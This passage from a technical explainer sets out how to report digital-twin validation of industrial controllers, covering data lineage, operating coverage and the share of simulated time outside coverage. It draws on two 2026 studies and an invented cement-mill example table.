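A plant manager can't tell from the word "passed" which row of the first table applies. The report also has to give the data lineage, meaning which records went into the twin, the controller and the test. It should then describe what those records cover and give the share of simulated time the controller spent outside that coverage.

*OperAItor* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle faults in a simulated chemical plant, is a good example of how to report a twin's lineage. It discloses that the twin used to check the agents' plans is an exact clone of the simulated plant, with the same equations and internal state. Readers can therefore tell that the results do not measure how the method would cope with an inaccurate twin.

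*DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to certify learned controllers, also states its scope clearly. Its guarantee covers a stated mix of 70% normal and 30% stress scenarios and requires separate calibration data. One example uses a papermaking twin, which the developers compared with held-out production data, including its step responses. That is a better check than forecast error alone. But the twin is proprietary, so outsiders cannot examine its lineage, and the guarantee does not cover differences between the twin and the paper machine.

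For an invented cement mill, the main entries in a report might look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Twin and controller both fitted to the same 24 months of records; the test scenarios come from the next six |
| Coverage | Feed rate 180 to 230 tonnes an hour; fan speed moved independently of feed in nine episodes |
| Time outside coverage | 6% of all simulated hours, 41% during simulated upsets |
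| Result within coverage | No breach in 1,000 runs |
| Result outside coverage | No breach, but no independent data to check the forecasts |
| Selection | Best of 20 versions on this twin, after three earlier designs failed |
| Deliberately bad controllers | Twin failed seven of 12 |
| Evidence from outside the records | Fan response measured on the mill in one two-hour test |

The average share of time outside coverage can hide a serious gap. In a simulated month, 1% is about seven hours, which is enough time for a breach, and those hours will probably fall during upsets. The report should give the share for each type of scenario and list the longest periods outside coverage.

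How engineers measure coverage matters just as much. On the weak-valve twin, the controller with a gain of 5.8 returns the level to its setpoint at every step, so the simulated levels stay well within the recorded range. Engineers who checked only levels would find almost no time outside coverage. But the old controller always closed the valve by 0.8 points per centimetre, and the new one closes it by 5.8, so nearly the whole run lies outside coverage when they check combinations of level and valve position.
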